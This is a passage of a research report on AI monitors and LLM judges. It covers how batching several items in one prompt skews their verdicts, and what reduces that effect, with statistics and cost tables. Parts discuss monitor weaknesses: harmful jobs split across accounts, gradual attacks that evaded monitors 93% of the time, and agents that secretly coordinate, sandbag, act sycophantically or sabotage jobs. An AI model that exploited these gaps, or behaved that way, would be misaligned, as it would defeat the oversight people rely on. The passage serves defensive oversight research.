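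The overseer also has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. A monitor that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A monitor that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also blocked 75.7% of clean replies, because wording varies harmlessly from run to run.

Monitors given a single transcript still scored near 50% on longer sessions, as the limit requires. When monitors were given two real runs and the rule, two of them scored up to 39 points lower on long sessions than on shorter ones, falling close to chance. The other five did as well or better on long sessions.

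The method works better for some kinds of violation than others. Xu also tested it on *sycophancy*, where an assistant agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The second run repeats the question, but with the user expressing the opposite opinion. Balanced accuracy averaged 83.9%, but ranged from 50% to 100% across individual models.

The monitors in these tests were older models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may follow the rule more reliably. But repeating a request isn't always possible, and a system that recognises the repeat as a test could behave well only then. Xu suggests that sandbagging raises a similar problem, since a weak result alone doesn't show whether the agent could have done better, but the experiments didn't test this.

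### Harm spread over many transcripts

An attacker can also divide a harmful job so that no single transcript looks bad. They might use one account to ask an agent to map a company's servers, another to ask it to explain an error message, and a third to ask for a script to copy files. Each request could be innocent, but together they may be steps in a break-in.

Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose that one in 10,000 groups of accounts is carrying out such an attack, and that each transcript from a particular group is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the group is attacking as if it is doing ordinary work. A single transcript raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to only 0.015%. If 30 transcripts from the group provide independent evidence, they multiply the odds of an attack by $1.5^{30}$, or about 190,000, which brings the probability to about 95%.

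This calculation only works if the overseer has a reason to group those 30 transcripts, such as a shared target or payment method. If it searches millions of transcripts and picks 30 because each looks slightly suspicious, it will find 30 even when nobody is attacking. Distributed attacks therefore get harder to find as harmless traffic grows.

Combining evidence doesn't always require one large prompt. In the example with 30 transcripts, a monitor could score each one alone and a simple program could add up the scores. Separate scoring fails when the evidence lies in the relation between transcripts. Suppose two agents each write a string of ten random binary digits. Normally the strings are independent, but when the agents are secretly coordinating, the second copies the first. Each string is equally random on its own in both cases, so scoring them separately gives 50% balanced accuracy.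 A monitor that compares them and blocks matching strings gets 99.95%, because independent strings match only once in 1,024 cases.

A *stateful monitor* keeps a record of earlier transcripts and uses it to judge later ones. It can group related activity continuously and send only the most suspicious groups to a language model, so most users experience no delay. *The Oversight Gap* describes a test of a related idea by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, in which an attacker spread a hidden task over several pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Gradual attacks evaded a group of monitors 93% of the time, and this fell to 47% when the group gained a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the pull requests. Attackers could still evade monitors that only received more of the raw history.

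Stein and colleagues apply the same principle to larger collections in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (2026). According to *The Oversight Gap*, they gather evidence across sets of 10 to 600 transcripts to find distributed misuse and reward hacking. Putting hundreds of transcripts into one prompt would be a poor way to do this, because monitors already miss a lot in long contexts.

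### Evidence or contamination?

Another item should change a verdict when it is evidence about the item being judged, and otherwise it should not. To make this exact, let $H$ be the claim that the judge has to assess, $x_1$ the item it concerns and $x_2$ another item. The second item is evidence if a well-informed judge would change its estimate on seeing it:

$$P(H \mid x_1, x_2) \neq P(H \mid x_1).$$

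The test depends on the claim as well as on the items. The table gives some fairly clear cases.

| What the judge has to decide | The other item | Should it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this student's answer correct? | Another student's answer with the same odd mistake | No |
| Did this student copy? | The same answer | Yes |
| Did this agent hold back on a task? | A run in which it solved the same task | Yes |
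| Did this agent break its instructions? | Much worse conduct by an unrelated agent | No |

By this standard, most of the influence Xie and Alanwar measured in their random batches was contamination. The order of the neighbours caused the largest part of that influence, and a random order is not evidence about anything. Even when two transcripts are relevant to each other, an overseer should reach the same verdicts whichever comes first in the prompt. If the real order of events matters, the transcripts can include dates.

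A judge's earlier verdicts are not extra evidence either, if the judge can still read the items it judged. If a monitor wrongly flags one transcript and then treats that flag as a reason to flag the next, it counts the same mistake twice. An earlier verdict can be useful when the judge no longer has the transcript, but only as a summary of what the transcript contained.

The gains that Yuan and colleagues found are harder to classify. An unrelated chatbot reply is no evidence of whether another reply is coherent, but it may help the judge decide what a score of 3 should mean. However, the judge then learns the scale from different texts in each batch. Using the same fixed examples for every text would avoid this, though in that experiment they achieved only about a quarter of the gain from mixed batches. A developer may therefore have to choose between scores that are more accurate on average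 and scores that don't depend on the batch.

Two transcripts from one user are another difficult case. Suppose a user asks an agent for a list of the employees who can approve payments and, in a separate session, has it write an urgent payment request in the finance director's name. If the overseer has to decide whether the user is preparing a fraud, each transcript is evidence about the other. But if it has to decide whether the agent opened files without permission while making the list, the forged request is irrelevant. An overseer that answers both questions in one prompt has to use the second transcript for one verdict and ignore it for the other.

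The forged request should make the list look more suspicious. If it makes the list look harmless by comparison, the overseer has made a contrast error, even though it was right to read the transcripts together. The forged request's influence should be limited to activity that could be part of the fraud, so it should hardly affect the verdict on the user's request for help with a holiday rota. The forged request should also count for less if several people share the account.

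Similar problems arise when different users' transcripts come from the same AI model. If the model deliberately sabotaged one job, that is some evidence that an odd error in another job was deliberate. This evidence applies equally to every job the model did, including those the overseer reads in other prompts. If the overseer is stricter only with transcripts that share a prompt with the sabotage, two identical errors can receive different verdicts because of how the overseer batched them. Describing the sabotage in the instructions for every transcript would give the overseer the same evidence each time.

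## What reduces contamination, and what does it cost?

When each verdict should depend only on its own item, a developer can judge each item in a separate prompt, or judge items together and try to stabilise the verdicts. Only separate prompts remove contamination completely. They used to be the expensive option, but vendors now charge much less for instructions that many prompts share, and batching long transcripts saves almost nothing.

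### Telling the judge to keep items apart

The easiest remedy is to add a line telling the judge to treat each item independently. Xie and Alanwar included such a line for grading and star ratings but not for harm, yet placing items in a new random batch changed about as many of the small models' decisions on grading as on harm. They didn't run the same task with and without the line, so the line may still have helped somewhat.

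Earlier tests on Chinese comments repeated the target comment inside the question and checked that the model could copy it word for word. The contamination remained, so the model was probably not just confusing one comment with another.

Rearranging the batch doesn't solve the problem either. Frohmann and colleagues improved ranking quality by giving every prompt a mix of strong and weak passages, but this didn't make the model's decisions more stable. The sets of passages that the untuned model kept after two different shuffles overlapped by 44% with or without the mixing.

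### Voting over several orders

In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) had a model answer the same batch several times, with the items in a different order each time, and took the majority answer for each item. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model scored 90.6% when it answered them one at a time.

| Orders in the vote | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 |
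|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 90.6% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 86.3% |

Voting recovered all the lost accuracy in batches of 32 and most of it in batches of 64, but with nine or more orders it could use more tokens than asking each question separately. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped voting on an item once the model gave the same answer twice in a row and rated itself confident both times. About 80% of items finished within two rounds. With this rule and at most five rounds, batches of 32 used 27% of the input tokens needed to ask these questions separately.

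The early exit is risky when contamination is the concern, because an item has mostly the same neighbours in both rounds. Two matching answers therefore don't show that the neighbours had no influence. The number of neighbours a hard item has in later rounds also depends on how easily the other items finished.

Accuracy can recover while individual verdicts still depend on the batch. Xie and Alanwar measured this by comparing the majority votes from the two shuffles in their experiment, which used nine orders of every batch.

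| Orders in each vote | Share of the original flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

On the harm task, for example, Qwen3-4B's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 6.9%.

Majority votes across contexts remove flips slowly because they help least with the items that flip most. Suppose an item gets a yes in 90% of contexts, and every vote draws new contexts independently. Two single verdicts on it differ 18% of the time, but two majority votes, each over nine contexts, differ 0.2% of the time. For an item that gets a yes in 60% of contexts, voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 39%.

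In practice the contexts aren't independent, because reordering a batch keeps the same neighbours. Suppose an answer passes in 80% of the orders of one batch and 30% of the orders of another. If each batch is judged in one random order, the two verdicts on the answer differ 62% of the time. If each verdict is a majority vote over nine random orders, they differ 89% of the time, because the vote usually gives the more common verdict for that batch. Voting therefore makes the neighbours' effect on an item like this more visible.

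Xie and Alanwar's threshold model shows how much each cause contributes. If the choice of neighbours had no effect, averaging the judge's hidden scores over nine orders would leave 34 to 37% of the flips, close to the one-third expected if flips fall with the square root of the number of orders. Under the same assumption, a majority vote would leave 42 to 45%, because it counts a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. The effect of the neighbours accounts for most of the gap between that range and the measured 52 to 60%. According to the model, two batches would still disagree on 4.5 to 8.9% of items even with an unlimited number of orders.

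### Voting over different batches

Drawing new neighbours for every vote also averages out their effect. Xie and Alanwar found that 8 to 14% of decisions differed between two votes over three different batches each, compared with 11 to 22% between two single batches. With enough batches, the vote on almost every item would settle on the verdict that item gets most often.

The majority verdict across several batches can still differ from the verdict an item gets alone. On harm and grading, verdicts from one random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 10.9 to 19.8% of decisions, and majority verdicts from fifteen batches differed on 8.4 to 17.8%. The average disagreement fell from 16.0% to 12.6%. Going from nine batches to fifteen reduced disagreement by at most 0.7 points.

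Voting reduces random variation around an item's usual batched verdict, but it doesn't change that verdict. If an answer is graded CORRECT alone but PARTIAL in 70% of random batches, a vote over fifteen batches returns PARTIAL 95% of the time. A developer who wants the verdict an item would get alone therefore has to grade it alone, but voting may be enough for one who only wants repeatable verdicts, especially since single-item verdicts were not consistently closer to the human labels.

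### Resetting the threshold

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because a judge becomes stricter or more lenient with a whole batch. A developer can correct this by moving the threshold until batches produce as many flags as single-item grading. This needs no labels, but it needs a finer score than the written grade, such as the probability of a yes decision.

Xie and Alanwar reset the threshold separately in each of the fifteen shuffles. This reduced the majority vote's average disagreement with single-item grading from 12.6% to 10.4% of decisions. The correction worked best where batching had lowered the flag rate most. On the harm task, disagreement fell from 17.8% to 8.9% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 17.6% to 9.8% for Granite-3.3-8B, but rose from 9.6% to 9.9% for Qwen3-8B.

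Moving the threshold can't fix a batch that raised the scores of some harmless comments and lowered those of some harmful ones, because lowering the threshold can only add flags and raising it can only remove them. In the closed model that moderated Chinese comments, resetting the threshold barely changed the share of changed decisions, which went from 6.5% to 6.6% on one collection and from 8.9% to 8.6% on the other.

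These figures may also be optimistic, because Xie and Alanwar chose each threshold using the same items they then tested it on. A threshold that suits one mix of items may be wrong for another. In the literature-screening experiment, batching made Llama-3.3-70B more inclusive in four reviews and stricter in the fifth, so no single correction would have worked for all five.

### Training the judge to be consistent

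A developer who controls the model's weights can train it to give an item the same score in different orders. Frohmann and colleagues do this by showing the model each training batch in two orders. If an item scores $s_1$ in the first order and $s_2$ in the second, with average $\bar{s}$, its contribution to the training loss is

$$(s_1 - y)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[(s_1 - \bar{s})^2 + (s_2 - \bar{s})^2\right],$$

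where $y$ is a target score and $\lambda$ sets the weight on consistency. The first term keeps the scores meaningful. Without it, training produced a model whose scores were consistent but had nothing to do with relevance. The target scores came from the same model before training, so the method doesn't need human labels or a stronger teacher.

This method produced the most stable of the five fine-tuned judges described earlier. The table compares it with alternatives built on the same model. Overlap compares the sets of passages that a judge kept after two shuffles. The last column covers the responses the judge chose as preferred and rejected examples for training another model.

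| Judge | Overlap of kept passages | Training pairs that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, one order | 44% | 88% |
| Untuned, average of ten orders | 71% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on one order | 66% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned on shuffled orders, no consistency term | 76% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned with the consistency term | 84% | 66% |

The consistent judge achieves this by reading each batch once, so it takes a tenth of the compute to run that averaging ten orders does. Training the main model took about 90 GPU-hours. However, the consistent judge still changed two-thirds of the training pairs, which is far too many if a particular choice matters.

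The two training orders contain the same neighbours, so the consistency term doesn't directly penalise the influence of membership, but it seems to reduce it anyway. Frohmann and colleagues replaced some passages and measured how much the ranking of the others changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 0.5 means unrelated rankings. The change was 0.031 for the judge trained with the consistency term and 0.099 for the judge trained on one order. Training therefore reduces contamination from both order and membership but doesn't guarantee separability.

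### Keeping items apart inside one prompt

Putting one item in each prompt removes the influence of neighbouring items, their verdicts and the item's position in the batch. Verdicts can still change for other reasons. In Xie and Alanwar's single-item prompts for harm and grading, rewording the instruction changed 3 to 8% of decisions, and renaming the label changed 1 to 3%.

A developer who runs the model directly can get the same isolation inside a shared prompt with an *attention mask*, which specifies which earlier tokens the model may use when it processes each new one. The mask adds 0 to the attention scores of permitted tokens and $-\infty$ to the scores of all others, which then get no weight because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. If the mask permits only the shared instructions and an item's own tokens, the model processes that item as if the other items weren't there.

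Full separability requires more than blocking the neighbours, because models also encode how far apart tokens are. The twentieth item is further from the instructions than the first, and that distance can affect its score. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) therefore numbers the tokens of every item as though that item came directly after the shared text. The paper tests both changes on a three-billion-parameter Llama model that ranked 25 films for each user. Agreement between orders is a rank correlation, where 1 means that two orders of the same films always gave the same ranking.

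| Version of the model | Agreement between orders | Ranking quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.886 | 0.768 |
| Shared position numbers only | 0.539 | 0.247 |
| Mask only | 0.919 | 0.730 |
| Mask and shared position numbers | 0.988 | 0.726 |

*Set-LLM* (2025) explains why shared position numbers do harm without a mask. If several items use the same numbers and the model can attend to all of them, it can't tell which words belong to which item. With both shared numbers and a mask, the rankings were almost independent of order, but their quality fell slightly. In a test on books with a seven-billion-parameter model, quality fell more, from 0.405 to 0.359. Bito and colleagues point out that isolation may discard useful comparisons between candidates, which would matter for a judge that is supposed to compare items.

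Their model scores each film from the film's own tokens, so it doesn't write a verdict afterwards. A judge that does write verdicts needs further protection. In several methods with masks, including the one in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024), the items can't attend to one another, but the text that the model writes after them attends to all of them. Such a method can remove the effect of order while leaving the effect of membership. For full separability, a developer has to control four things:

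| Part of the prompt or answer | What the developer has to ensure |
|---|---|
| The item | It attends only to the shared instructions and itself |
| The verdict | It attends only to the instructions, its own item and its own earlier tokens |
| Position numbers | They are the same in every slot, for both item and verdict |
| The item's label | It doesn't reveal the slot, as "c13" would |

Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, meet the conditions on attention and position for questions about shared passages. The model writes all the answers in parallel, one token of each at a time, and no answer attends to another question or its answer. They compared these answers with those from separate prompts for six models on up to four collections. On the two multiple-choice collections, where each answer is a single token, 99.1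 to 100% of answers were identical. On the collections with longer answers, 91.3 to 98.1% were identical, and they attribute the differences to rounding. A judge that writes one digit per item resembles the multiple-choice case, so a mask should leave it with very few flips.

The method answered four to seven times as many questions per second as ordinary separate prompts on one collection of short passages. Most of the gain comes from asking many questions about the same passage, whereas a batch of transcripts has one question for each long text. With one question per passage, the method was never faster than separate prompts that reuse stored results for their shared text. The software is a research version that Glavas and colleagues haven't tested in a production system. For most monitors, separate prompts are a simpler way to isolate items and are probably no slower.

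### What isolation costs

*Prefix caching* removes most of the cost of resending the instructions with every item. The vendor stores the model's intermediate results for the opening text of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. The items remain in separate prompts, so caching doesn't let one item affect another.

Suppose the shared text has $S$ tokens, each item has $L$ tokens, a batch holds $k$ items, and a cached token costs a fraction $c$ of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar's formulas give the input cost per item if we ignore the model's output and the cost of first storing the shared text. The table shows this cost in full-price tokens for $S = 2{,}000$, $k = 25$ and $c = 0.1$.

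| Format | Formula | Short item ($L = 500$) | Transcript ($L = 50{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | $S + L$ | 2,500 | 52,000 |
| Alone, with cache | $cS + L$ | 700 | 50,200 |
| Batched, no cache | $S/k + L$ | 580 | 50,080 |
| Batched, with cache | $cS/k + L$ | 508 | 50,008 |
| Nine orders of a cached batch | $9(cS/k + L)$ | 4,572 | 450,072 |

For short items, batching without a cache cuts the cost by 77%. Once the instructions are cached, grading items one at a time costs only 38% more than grading them in a cached batch. It also costs less than an uncached batch of fewer than $1/c$ items, where $c$ is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the uncached price. Here $1/c$ is ten.

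Voting looks inefficient at these token counts. Judging a cached batch in even two orders takes 1,016 tokens per short item, more than the 700 for a cached single-item prompt, which has no contamination.

Batching transcripts of 50,000 tokens saves less than 4% without a cache and 0.4% with one, because the instructions are such a small part of the prompt. A batch of 25 would also contain 1.25 million tokens, more than the lengths at which monitors already miss many dangerous actions.

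Caching also weakens the original case for batching. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used prompts with 12 worked examples. If each example is as long as a question, and that length of text costs one unit to process, a question costs 13 units when asked alone and 3 units in a batch of six. With the examples cached at a tenth of the price, a question asked alone costs 2.2 units. Cheng and colleagues also found that batching reduced accuracy most when the inputs were longest, although their longest tables averaged only 216 tokens.

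The price of cached tokens depends on the vendor. Xie and Alanwar, who checked in September 2026, report that cached tokens cost at most a tenth of the normal input price on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards. The shared text must be at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model, so the 2,000 tokens in the example would be too short for some models. Developers who host a model themselves can reuse text of any length at almost no cost.

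Batching keeps its cost advantage when both the instructions and the items are short. With 200 tokens of instructions and 100 per item, a prompt with one item uses 300 tokens, while a batch of 25 uses 108 per item. The instructions are too short to cache. If the model's minimum for caching were 1,024 tokens, the developer could add worked examples until the shared text reached that length. The cached text would then be billed as about 102 full-price tokens per prompt, and adding the item would bring the total to 202. That is still nearly twice the batched cost, so a developer with millions of unambiguous comments may reasonably prefer batches.

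To use a cache, a developer must put all the shared text, including the request for a verdict, before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts end with that request, so they would need reordering. Grading items one at a time also takes more calls, each with its own delay, though a developer can run many at once.

Caching a transcript also helps when a monitor has several questions about it and should answer each independently. Asking ten questions separately about a 50,000-token transcript would be billed as 500,000 tokens without a cache, but as the equivalent of about 95,000 with one, because only the first reading is charged at full price.

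### A test that needs no labels

Anyone who runs a batched judge can use their own items to make the comparisons that Xie and Alanwar recommend, without knowing the correct verdicts. A full test takes six runs on the same items.

| Run | Compare with | What the flip rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random batches | – | Reference |
| 2. New random batches | Run 1 | The surroundings plus ordinary instability |
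| 3. Run 1 repeated exactly | Run 1 | Random variation and rounding |
| 4. Run 1 with new item labels | Run 1 | Sensitivity to labels |
| 5. Run 1 with a reworded instruction | Run 1 | Sensitivity to wording |
| 6. Each item alone | Runs 1 and 2 | The whole effect of batching |

If run 2 changes many more decisions than runs 3 to 5, the verdicts depend on the batch, and the developer should isolate the items. If run 2 changes about as many decisions as a new label or wording does, the judge is unstable for other reasons, and isolation alone won't fix it. If the two sets of random batches agree with each other but differ from single-item grading, the developer should compare the flag rates, because a new threshold may correct most of the difference.

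A third set of random batches can show how much of the difference from single-item grading is systematic. Let $B$ be the share of items whose usual verdict in a batch differs from their verdict alone. Let $D_3$ be the share whose decisions in all three batches differ from the single-item decision, and let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the shares that get exactly one yes and exactly two. Xie and Alanwar prove that, on average over random batches,

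$$B \ge D_3 - \tfrac{1}{3}\min(U_1, U_2).$$

The subtraction accounts for items that differ three times by chance. If $D_3$ is 8%, $U_1$ is 9% and $U_2$ is 6%, the usual verdict in batches differs from the usual single-item verdict for at least about 6% of items, so voting over more batches would not restore their single-item verdicts. In Xie and Alanwar's data, this minimum ranged from 0.4% to 7.1% on harm and grading.

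With 1,000 items, a 10% flip rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, or somewhat more if items in the same batch tend to flip together. With caching, the six runs would use about 3.2 million full-price input tokens if the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each item takes 500.

Testing a monitor requires a different sample, because 1,000 routine transcripts may contain only a few dozen flags. The developer can add transcripts that the monitor flagged in the past and report their flip rate separately. That rate should come from comparing two new runs. Comparing a new run with the original flags would bias it, since some of those transcripts were flagged only because of an unusual batch.

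A developer whose monitor receives transcripts grouped by user or by job should also run it on those groups and compare the results with single-item grading.

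## Which oversight designs are exposed, and how could they be built?

*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help supervise AI systems whose work people can't check on their own, either because it is too difficult or because there is too much of it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation run in which a research agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person roughly 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

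An AI judge can do the reading, but whether contamination threatens its verdicts depends on what else its designers put in the prompt.

### What published monitors read

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) used AI reviewers to find transcripts in which a model cheated on an evaluation, because reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models as monitors on 2,904 transcripts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. The table shows what these monitors and two others receive in one call.

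| Monitor | Contents of one call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | One transcript, a list of known ways to cheat, and details of the task | Each kind of cheating found, with a confidence from 1 to 10 |
| Apollo Research | One transcript and a severity scale for one kind of failure | Severity from 1 to 10 |
| Pramod and colleagues | One transcript, or part of it, up to the current message | A suspicion score, updated during the run |
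| *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* | One transcript without the agent's reasoning | Suspicion from 1 to 10 |
| Martin and Roger | One dialogue | True or false |

All five judge one case per call, so one case can't contaminate another. Within a single transcript, though, one judgment could still affect the next. The judges in Transect, for example, divide a run into phases and label each one. But the phases belong to the same piece of work, so a judge has good reason to read each in light of the others.

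It is harder to tell how AI companies' own monitors work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, covers monitors that review the work of a company's own agents after the fact. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their monitors of this kind.

In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes monitors that read the model's outputs, and in some cases the prompts too. In the section on these monitors, Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges each call includes. It seems likely to be one, because Martin and Roger describe their single-dialogue prompt as similar to Anthropic's. A later stage drops 95% of the flags and uses summaries to pick out the most worrying actions for people to review. If any part of this pipeline puts several transcripts in one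 prompt, it is probably this stage.

GovAI recommends that companies publish, among other things, the share of outputs they monitor and the share of test attacks that reach a human reviewer. Its five recommendations don't include publishing the number of transcripts per prompt. A company could state this number in one sentence, and outsiders could then see where verdicts might affect one another.

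### Preference labels

Some oversight designs require one judge to assess several items together. The most common is preference labeling, in which a judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and developers train a model on the choices.

When position bias alone decides a verdict and the developer randomises the order of the responses, the label is effectively random. About half of these labels will be wrong where one response really is better. GPT-5.4 reversed at least 17% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the order changed, so at that rate it would mislabel at least 8% of pairs because of position bias alone. These errors are noise, which more data can partly average out.

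A fixed order is worse because, if a newer model's response always comes second and the judge favours the second position, the labels will overstate the newer model's quality. The developer can instead ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and keep only the pairs where the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of calls, and the discarded pairs are mostly those whose two responses are similar in quality, which may be the ones a well-trained model most needs to learn from.

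### Group rankings as rewards

Several training methods sample a group of responses to one request and reward each response relative to the rest. In a version that *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes, a judge ranks all $G$ responses in a single prompt. A response with $p$ others ranked above it gets the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{2p}{G-1}.$$

With five responses, the rewards from best to worst are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. If their order in the prompt leads the judge to swap the second and third responses, one gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5. Because the rewards always add up to zero, a judge can't wrongly favour one response without penalising another. The best of five poor responses earns the same reward as the best of five good ones. This membership effect is part of the design, and is acceptable only if the developer wants to know which response is better, not whether any of them is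 good.

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) argues that a model that reads all the responses together ranks them more reliably than one that scores each alone, because scoring them separately involves no comparison. The argument is plausible, but the training data weaken it somewhat, because the target order among equally correct responses comes mainly from a model that scores each response separately.

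*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) limits the effect of ranking errors by having a verifier check each response first. The judge ranks only the responses that pass, so a ranking error cannot make a rejected response the winner. The judge can also declare ties, which helps because a judge that must rank two equally good responses has little to base its choice on except incidental features such as their order. If it ranks A first, ties B and C, and ranks D last, the rewards after centring are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

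Order effects are a recognised problem in this work. *R³-SQL* (2026), which ranks candidate database queries, trains its ranker on pairs of one correct and one incorrect query, shown in both orders. Its reward formula gives 1 for a correct choice and 1.5 if the ranker makes the same correct choice after the swap. But a pair has only two orders, while a list of eight has 40,320, so consistency on pairs needn't carry over to lists. Swapping the order also doesn't test whether different neighbours would change the ranker's choice.

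Frohmann and colleagues' experiments suggest that scores from a shared prompt can be unreliable training data. GPT-5.4's choice of preferred and rejected responses changed between shuffles 49% of the time. An item can also be designed to influence the verdicts on others, according to studies that Xie and Alanwar cite.

### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which made the better case. The hope is that people, or weaker models, can judge an argument about a question they couldn't answer themselves.

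In a debate, a rebuttal is supposed to change how the judge sees the other side's argument, so much of the influence between the two sides is legitimate. But the verdict should not depend on which answer is labelled A, who speaks first or who has the last word. In the similar task of judging pairs of long texts, GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on about half of the pairs when the two texts swapped places.

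A developer can swap the labels in a finished debate and ask for a new verdict. Testing the effect of speaking order usually takes a new debate, because later speeches answer earlier ones. If the debaters write each round's speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's, the developer can also swap the speeches within each round. Each debate needs its own prompt, because the outcome of one debate should not affect the verdict on an unrelated one.

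### Summaries that merge transcripts

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A single request to click a button might be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and it's impossible to tell which from that request alone. The system therefore condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report that assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.

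Each summary is written in isolation, but the report combines them. One alarming interaction can reasonably change the overall assessment of a user, but it could also make the same user's ordinary requests look sinister, or make a moderately worrying one seem too minor to mention. If a report covered several users, one user's conduct could affect the description of another.

Human raters found 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Those rates are good for a single summary, but a report on 300 interactions would draw on about six incomplete ones. Sumers and colleagues found the merged reports highly reliable in practice, though they say the quality of these reports is harder to measure. When a report suggested misuse, reviewers read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This is a sound way to check a report's claims but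 a poor way to find omissions, because a report that wrongly made a user look harmless would not have prompted anyone to read further.

### Monitors with a running memory

A stateful monitor carries notes or scores from earlier transcripts into later prompts. As in a batch, one transcript can affect how others are judged, but the influence runs only forwards and mistakes last longer. A wrong note can affect every later transcript until something removes it, whereas a wrong verdict in a batch of 25 can affect at most 24 others.

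Temkit's experiments, in which a history of earlier verdicts shifted judgements of new items, are close to this situation. Xie and Alanwar also cite a 2024 study by Echterhoff and colleagues in which models carried earlier decisions forward in sequential tasks. Neither study tested a monitor that keeps notes on agents. Notes that record facts and link to the source transcript should be safer than notes that record suspicion, because a later judge can check the facts.

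A monitor with memory can also be right to suspect an attack but flag the wrong item. Pramod and colleagues tested attacks in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests within one transcript. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But all the set-ups were poor at raising their first flag after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attack was complete. Memory can't be the only cause, because one set-up saw just the agent's current message. Still, a monitor whose memory spans many transcripts could make the same mistake across them, flagging a harmless transcript because of what came before it.

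### Correlated errors

Judging items together also makes a monitor's error rate harder to measure. Hida and colleagues cautioned that errors within a prompt may be correlated. If they are, a developer learns less about the error rate from 25 verdicts in one prompt than from 25 verdicts in separate prompts.

Suppose the error on each verdict has variance $\sigma^2$, errors in the same batch have correlation $r$, and errors in different batches are unrelated. The errors in a batch of $k$ then add up to a total with variance

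$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2 = k\sigma^2\,[1 + (k-1)r].$$

The factor in square brackets is 1 when the errors are independent. So $n$ batched verdicts carry as much information about the error rate as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent ones. The table shows what 1,000 verdicts are worth.

| Correlation within a prompt | Batches of 5 | Batches of 25 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 962 | 806 | 503 |
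| 0.05 | 833 | 455 | 168 |
| 0.20 | 556 | 172 | 48 |

Even a weak correlation between errors in the same batch matters when batches are large. Suppose a monitor misses 100 of 1,000 harmful test transcripts. If its errors are independent, the estimated miss rate is 10%, give or take 1.9 percentage points. If it judges the transcripts in batches of 25 and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.05, the margin widens to 2.8 points. If the monitor missed none of the 1,000, the developer could be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 0.3% with independent errors, but only that it was below about 0.7% with correlated ones.

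In the formula, $k$ counts only the verdicts in each prompt that enter the estimate. A miss rate depends only on harmful transcripts, so $k$ is 25 if the developer fills every prompt with test attacks. If each prompt holds one attack and 24 routine transcripts, no two attacks share a prompt and the margin of error stays at 1.9 points. That test is also more realistic, since a real attack would mostly be judged alongside harmless transcripts, but it needs 1,000 prompts instead of 40.

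The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. When Xie and Alanwar allowed for items sharing prompts, the uncertainty of their membership estimates became 0.90 to 1.19 times as large. This hints at a modest correlation for small judges on short texts, but the estimates are of differences between flip rates, not of error rates. A developer can measure $r$ by assigning labelled items to batches at random and checking whether the error rate varies more between batches than chance would explain. With a 10% miss rate and 25 attacks per prompt, the standard deviation of the miss rate between batches would be 6 percentage points by chance alone, and about 9 with a correlation of 0.05.

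The same formula applies to a panel of judges that score the same transcript. Apollo Research compared judges' scores with reference scores and found that the errors of two Claude models could correlate at up to 0.78. Three judges with errors that correlated are equivalent to only $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.78)$, or about 1.2, independent judges. Mistakes in the reference scores, which also came from language models, would inflate this correlation, because every judge would appear to make the same error. But the Gemini models' errors were not as strongly correlated with each other, so mistakes in the reference scores can't explain all of the correlation between Claude models. Apollo Research recommends averaging judges from different companies.

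Averaging might not help much against contamination, however. If a batch pushes all the judges in the same direction, their average moves too.

### Isolated verdicts first, joint search second

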